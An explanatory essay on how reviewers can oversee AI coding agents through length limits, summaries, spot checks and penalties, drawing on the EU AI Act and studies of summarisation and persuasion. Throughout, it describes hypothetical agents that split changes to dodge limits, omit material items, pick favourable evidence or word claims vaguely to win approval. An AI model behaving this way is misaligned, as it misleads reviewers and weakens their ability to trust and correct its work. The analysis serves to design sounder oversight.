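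Rules about length, format and wording don't stop the sender from complicating the thing it describes, as in the example where the agent replaced one large risk with six small ones. A team could address this directly by limiting complexity, for example by refusing pull requests of more than 400 lines or requiring each one to do a single job.

An agent can comply with a length limit by splitting its work. Suppose it divides a 2,000-line change into five pull requests of 400 lines, and a fault arises from two lines that work badly together. If those lines are in random places, the chance that both are in the same pull request is only about one in five. Otherwise, a reviewer will see them together only if she checks the other pull requests. The limit would work better if it applied to the whole task, or if someone reviewed the combined change before release.

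Some good changes have to be large. Fixing a security hole may mean correcting the same call in forty files, and a strict length limit would delay the repair. An exemption for necessary complexity is sensible, but someone other than the agent has to decide what is necessary.

### The EU AI Act

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act is closer to a plain-language rule than to a length cap. It requires the provider of a *high-risk* system, such as one that screens job applicants, to give *deployers*, the organisations that use the system, instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions must cover, among other things, the system's purpose, its accuracy, known risks and the measures that help people oversee it.

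Article 13 does not specify whether conciseness or completeness should take priority when instructions cannot be both. A provider that fears a penalty for omitting something has good reason to favour completeness, and the U.S. Supreme Court expected company managers to respond in the same way. The article also governs the manual but not the number of daily outputs, so a system with an excellent ten-page manual could still send its overseer 500 recommendations a day.

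Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, and override or stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Awareness alone may not help much. In Jin and colleagues' game, most readers knew that complicated reports tended to hide low numbers, but they still guessed too high. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 also requires two people to confirm a match separately, with some exceptions. This requirement changes the procedure, so it doesn't depend on anyone remembering a warning.

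Neither article applies yet. Their duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Most coding agents would fall outside both groups.

The Act sets no maximum length for the instructions or for the technical documentation that authorities may inspect. It provides a simplified form of that documentation for small companies, but the purpose is to reduce the work of writing it. No other AI law appears to cap the length of safety documentation. American securities law offers a partial model. Since 2020, it has required companies whose risk section exceeds 15 pages to add a summary of no more than two pages, though it doesn't limit the length of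 the full section.

### When a rule protects the reviewer

A developer might adopt a simplification requirement even if no law requires it, provided its reviewers are sceptical enough. In the example with ordinary tests, where 40 percent of changes are sound, an agent that could choose from four or more results got nothing approved. If it committed to one named test, the reviewer would approve half of its changes. The agent and the reviewer would both gain, so the agent has reason to propose the rule.

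The agent's interest is the opposite when the reviewer trusts it. If 70 percent of changes are sound, she approves by default. With one named test, she approves 65 percent of changes and gets 0.47. If the agent can choose from ten results, she approves 99 percent and gets 0.41, barely more than the 0.40 she would get by approving everything unread. Requiring the named test helps her, but the agent would lose a third of its approvals by complying, so it will look for ways around the rule. Reviewers who approve by default therefore need someone to enforce it.

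Enforcement requires access to what the agent left out. A maintainer can count words or check that every field is filled in, but can't tell from the submission alone whether it is short because the work was simple or because the agent dropped the awkward part. Someone has to be able to compare submissions with the full record at least occasionally, and the penalty for omitting a material item has to exceed what the agent gains by omitting it.

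The limit must also match what the reviewer can read. Cutting a submission from 2,000 items to 200 helps little if she reads ten. If she can read everything the rule allows and the agent doesn't choose what is left out, she is back in the position of the reader for whom full disclosure works, at least for the faults the rule's author thought to ask about.

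## Summaries and spot checks

The agent can still submit all 200 items, and they stay on file, but a summary shows the reviewer only the few that someone has chosen. In the earlier example, 20 percent of work was unsound, and the reviewer gained 1 from approving sound work and lost 3 from approving unsound work. Suppose a summary of unsound work includes its one material item with probability r, and she approves unless she sees that item. Her average payoff is then 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 × (1 − r), which simplifies to 0.2 + 0.6r.

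If she reads ten of the 200 items at random, r is 0.05 and she gets 0.23. A summary that includes the material item only half the time gives her 0.50. But if an agent that wants approval writes the summary, it can leave the item out every time, in which case she gets only 0.20. If 30 percent of work were unsound, she would do better to reject everything than to rely on a summary with an r below 0.22.

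### Three possible authors

The agent that did the work can summarise it with the least effort. The reviewer can rely on its summary only if the agent aims to help her decide well, or stands to lose more from an omission than it gains. Even an agent that shares her aims might leave things out to steer her attention, as the teacher did. And an agent that misunderstood the task will tend to misdescribe the result, even if its aims are good. If it missed that the database keeps times in UTC, it may handle time zones wrongly and also fail to mention them.

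An independent person is less likely to share the agent's misunderstandings. Her aims are suitable as long as her pay doesn't depend on approvals and the agent's developer didn't choose her. However, she has to read the 200 items, so she has the same attention problem as the reviewer. If she has time for only 100 of them, chosen at random, r is 0.5. Her effort is easiest to justify when many people use her summary, as with *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarise new research for other experts.

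Another AI system can read all 200 items of every submission, but a system trained on readers' ratings may have learned to write what readers like. Its errors may also overlap with those of other AI systems. Suppose two AI summarisers each miss 20 percent of material items. If their misses are independent, only 4 percent of those items are missing from both summaries, and a reviewer who reads both gets 0.78. If they miss the same items, the second summary adds nothing and she gets 0.68. Two copies of one model are probably closer to the second case, and a copy of the model that wrote the change may also repeat its misunderstandings.

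Each claim in a summary needs a link to something the reviewer can check, such as a line of code or the log of a test run, no matter who writes the summary. Without one, she can judge the claim only by how much she trusts its author.

### How machine summaries change the original

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the scientific abstracts and articles they summarised. They looked for three ways a summary can broaden a finding: dropping a quantity, so that a result about some people seems to apply to everyone; changing the past tense to the present; and turning a finding into a recommendation. One abstract reported that a procedure on leg veins "was safe and could be performed successfully" in a certain group of patients. A model's summary described the procedure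 as "a safe and effective treatment option".

Summaries from six of the ten models were significantly more likely than the original abstracts to contain broad conclusions. For full medical articles, the odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts writing in *NEJM Journal Watch*. If 40 percent of the expert summaries had contained one, that odds ratio would imply about 76 percent for the models, so broad conclusions would be about 1.9 times as common, not 4.85 times.

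Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Setting them to produce the least random output cut the odds by 76 percent. The Claude models and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not differ significantly from the abstracts in how often they drew broad conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the broader conclusions were true, and 54 percent of the abstracts already contained a broad conclusion. They ran their last tests in March 2025. Models released since then may do better, although most of the newer models in the study did worse than the older ones.

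In code review, a summary could similarly turn "all 14 tests that ran on Linux passed" into "the change passes its tests". A second AI summary might not correct the first, since most of the models erred in the same direction. But the study did not test whether they broadened the same findings, and the calculation with two summarisers depends on that.

Summaries can also change the tone of the source. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four small or older models summarise news interviews and product reviews. Another model classified the sentiment, and in about 22 percent of cases the summary's sentiment differed from the source's. Complete reversals were much rarer. About 2 percent of the product review summaries turned a negative review into a positive one, and 3 to 7 percent, depending on the model,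 turned a negative review into a neutral one.

About 6 percent of the summaries in that study resembled the opening of the source noticeably more than its middle. An agent that puts good news first might therefore influence a summariser as well as a tired reader. One of the remedies Alessa and colleagues single out is to summarise the beginning, middle and end separately and give each the same space.

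### How people use AI summaries

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people what they thought of four products and whether they would buy them for a friend. Participants saw a product's description, then an AI summary and customer reviews, in either order. The researchers had rewritten some summaries to reverse their tone.

The summaries shifted people's opinions, negative ones more than positive ones. When a summary conflicted with the reviews, people sided more with the reviews. Summaries had more influence when people read them first, but the order made little difference to the influence of the reviews. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful and often underestimated the effect of the summaries. These results are another reason for a code reviewer to look at a change before she sees an AI's view of it, although she has more at stake than someone imagining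 a purchase for a friend.

A summary can influence people without telling them anything new. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested summaries written only from the headlines and snippets of the search results people were already looking at. The summaries affected people's attitudes, and those who saw one did not spend significantly more or less time reading.

Participants in both experiments could see the underlying material too, and neither experiment compared people who had only a summary with people who had only the full text. Beshears and colleagues made that comparison with mutual fund prospectuses, and the short version did not lead to worse choices. But the regulator had decided what the short version must contain, and nobody was using it to hide a particular fact.

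### Checks that take less effort

Older experiments help explain when links from claims to evidence are useful. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had people choose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a highlighted path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. The researchers measured *over-reliance*, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

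In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted path reduced over-reliance in large mazes but made no clear difference in small or medium ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of solving the problem themselves or agreeing. In a small maze, finding the way takes about as little effort as following the highlighted path, but in a large one it takes much more. Later studies in the same paper found less over-reliance when explanations were easier to use and when correct answers paid more.

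By this argument, a reviewer has much more reason to check a claim that links to the one relevant line than one that links to a 3,000-line log. But the experiments were a favourable test of explanations, because every wrong explanation contained a visible error. An agent could link a false claim to a line of code that appears to support it.

Easier checking may also make senders vaguer. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) models a sender who addresses the public, some of whom may verify what it discloses. As verification gets easier, the sender does best by making its public information less informative. An agent might likewise replace "returns zero for an empty list", which a reviewer can test in seconds, with "handles unusual input well". By contrast, easier checking led the agent to supply better evidence in the single-reviewer example that used Matysková and Montes's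 model. Requiring every claim to name a test that could prove it wrong would make the vaguer wording harder to use.

### Who picks the items

As with test results, a reviewer learns little from checking ten items if the agent picked them. Picking them at random protects her from this, just as reading in random order protected her from the agent's choice of where to put an item. But she may do better still if she first makes the agent commit to specific claims.

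Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study a listener who can check only one aspect of a speaker's case. In one of their examples, the case has three aspects, and the listener should accept it if at least two are good. Suppose a change has three safeguards against data loss and is sound if at least two work. Each has a 50% chance of working, independently of the others, and the reviewer has time to test only one.

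| How the reviewer decides | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Approves or rejects everything without a test | 50% |
| Approves if the agent can show her any one working safeguard | 37.5% |
| Tests one safeguard at random and approves if it works | 25% |
| Has the agent name two working safeguards, tosses a coin to pick one, and approves if it works | 18.75% |

Under the last rule, the reviewer approves every sound change. If only one safeguard works, the agent also has to name a broken one, so she rejects the change half the time. If none works, she always rejects it. Mistakes therefore happen only when exactly one safeguard works. That is true of three eighths of changes, and she approves half of those, so her error rate is 3/16, or about 19 percent. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule with a single check does better, and that the best rule without a coin toss has an error rate of 25 percent.

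Glazer and Rubinstein's model assumes that the speaker always wants acceptance, that a check is accurate and that the listener settles on her rule in advance. The speaker loses nothing by lying except the chance of acceptance. Under these assumptions, one check achieves less when every aspect has to be good. Suppose a change has only two safeguards and both must work. The speaker can present a change with only one working safeguard as sound, and it will pass if the reviewer tests the one that works. Glazer and Rubinstein show that the error rates for sound changes, for changes where only the first safeguard works and for changes where only the second works must add up to at least 1. With two aspects, however, some rule always keeps the overall share of wrong decisions to one third or less.

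*Selected Facts* gives conditions under which a receiver makes the ideal decision every time, even though the sender picks the evidence. In some cases, she has to allow for the fact that the sender may not show the strongest fact in its favour.

In some settings, a single random check can reveal everything the sender knows. In *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, Carroll and Egorov (2019) give the example of a programmer who wants a firm to believe the sum of his mathematics and coding skills is as high as possible. The firm can test only one skill, and it asks him to choose the probability of each test. If he is honest, he sets the probabilities in proportion to his skills.

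Suppose he scores 0.6 in mathematics and 0.2 in coding, so he asks for the mathematics test with probability 0.75. The firm can then learn both scores from either test. If it gives the mathematics test and sees 0.6, it infers that his coding score is a third as high, or 0.2. If it gives the coding test and sees 0.2, it infers that his mathematics score is 0.6.

He gains nothing by pretending that his skills are equal. He would then face each test half the time. The firm would estimate his total at 1.2 after the mathematics test and 0.4 after the coding test. The average is 0.8, which is his true total.

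For this to work, the test must be accurate and the firm must know how the candidate benefits from its beliefs. Carroll and Egorov show that full learning is possible when being good at one skill adds no more to the candidate's payoff if he is also good at the other. It fails when the skills are strict complements, for example when only the weaker one counts. A candidate with one strong skill then gains a lot by claiming both, so the firm must always test mathematics to deter those who lack it and always test coding to deter those who lack that.

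Approving a pull request is closer to the case where the method fails. A change that does its job but breaks something else is unsound, so the agent gains only if the change appears both to do its job and to break nothing else. The reviewer needs more than one check for a decision like this.

### What random checks can find

Even 20 spot checks may miss every false claim. If a submission makes many claims and 5 percent of them are false, a reviewer who checks 20 at random finds at least one false claim with probability 1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64. If the submission makes 200 claims and only one is false, the probability is 20/200 = 0.10.

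| Claims checked | Finds one if 5% of many are false | Finds the only false one in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 10% |
| 59 | 95% | 30% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |
| 190 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every false claim she checks. If she recognises only half of them, the figures in the first row fall to 40 and 5 percent. A clean result also does not rule out many false claims. If 14 percent of all claims were false, 20 checks would still find nothing about one time in 20.

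Sampling is better at catching an agent that makes false claims regularly than one that does so once. If an agent puts one false claim among 200 in every submission, a reviewer who checks 20 claims each time has a 99.5 percent chance of catching at least one over 50 submissions. But if the agent lies only once, about the change where it matters most, the reviewer has only a 10 percent chance of catching it.

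### A short summary with sampled claims

A short summary makes it much easier to catch a false claim. Suppose the agent must summarise its 200 items in ten claims, each with a link, and the reviewer checks five at random after the agent submits the summary. If one claim is false, she has a 50 percent chance of catching it. If she checked five of the original 200 items instead, she would have a 2.5 percent chance of catching a single false one.

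It is now safer for the agent to write a truthful summary that omits the material item. To discourage this, someone also has to sample the 190 items left out of the summary and judge whether any belonged in it. With 15 checks, the chance of finding the omitted item is 15/190, or about 8 percent.

A penalty can partly make up for the low chance of discovery. Suppose that approval is worth 1 to the agent, that an honest summary would lead to rejection, and that deception is discovered with probability q, which leads to rejection and a penalty F. The agent then gains on average from deception unless F is at least (1 − q)/q. F must be at least 1 to deter a false claim in the summary and nearly 12 to deter an omission.

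Such a heavy penalty could make an honest agent include everything that anyone might later call material, as the U.S. Supreme Court feared company managers would. A length cap prevents this, but it can force an honest agent to leave out material items. It would be fairer to penalise an omission only when the missing item mattered more than something in the summary.

For an AI agent, the penalty might be a lower reward in training or the loss of permission to submit changes without close supervision. If developers train the agent on the results of the checks, it may learn to be thorough. It may also learn to omit only what checkers tend to miss, so checkers should vary what they look for.

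The organisation should also keep the full record after approval. When a fault appears months later, it can check whether the agent had recorded the problem but left it out of the summary. This catches some omissions that sampling missed, though only after they have done harm.

### What no check would touch

A reviewer can check every claim in a summary and still be misled by its emphasis. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, had 336 people decide whether to change American defence spending while talking to a chatbot. Although the researchers controlled the content, chatbots that framed it in terms of particular values changed people's choices, compared with a neutral chatbot. Some people whose values conflicted with the framing instead held more firmly to their original preference.

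Random checks are also poor at finding faults that appear only when someone reads two items together. If the reviewer checks 20 of 200 items, she has a less than 1 percent chance of seeing both items involved in such a fault. She might do better by following one operation, such as a refund, through all the code it uses.

The most serious gap is information that was never in the record. If the agent didn't test what happens when a payment arrives twice, the reviewer could check all 200 of its test results without finding the problem. A penalty for omitting items from the summary would not apply either. Carroll and Egorov's result has the same limit, because it takes the list of things to verify as given.

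To find a missing item, the reviewer has to sample from a list that the agent didn't write. Suppose a change affects 50 functions, three of which have no test, and the reviewer can list all 50 from the repository. If she picks ten at random and looks for a test of each, she finds at least one untested function about half the time. The requirements for the change, written before the agent started work, could serve the same purpose. But a list of existing functions can't show that the change needed a new one, such as a check on who may issue a refund, so someone has to think of that function before anyone can look for it.
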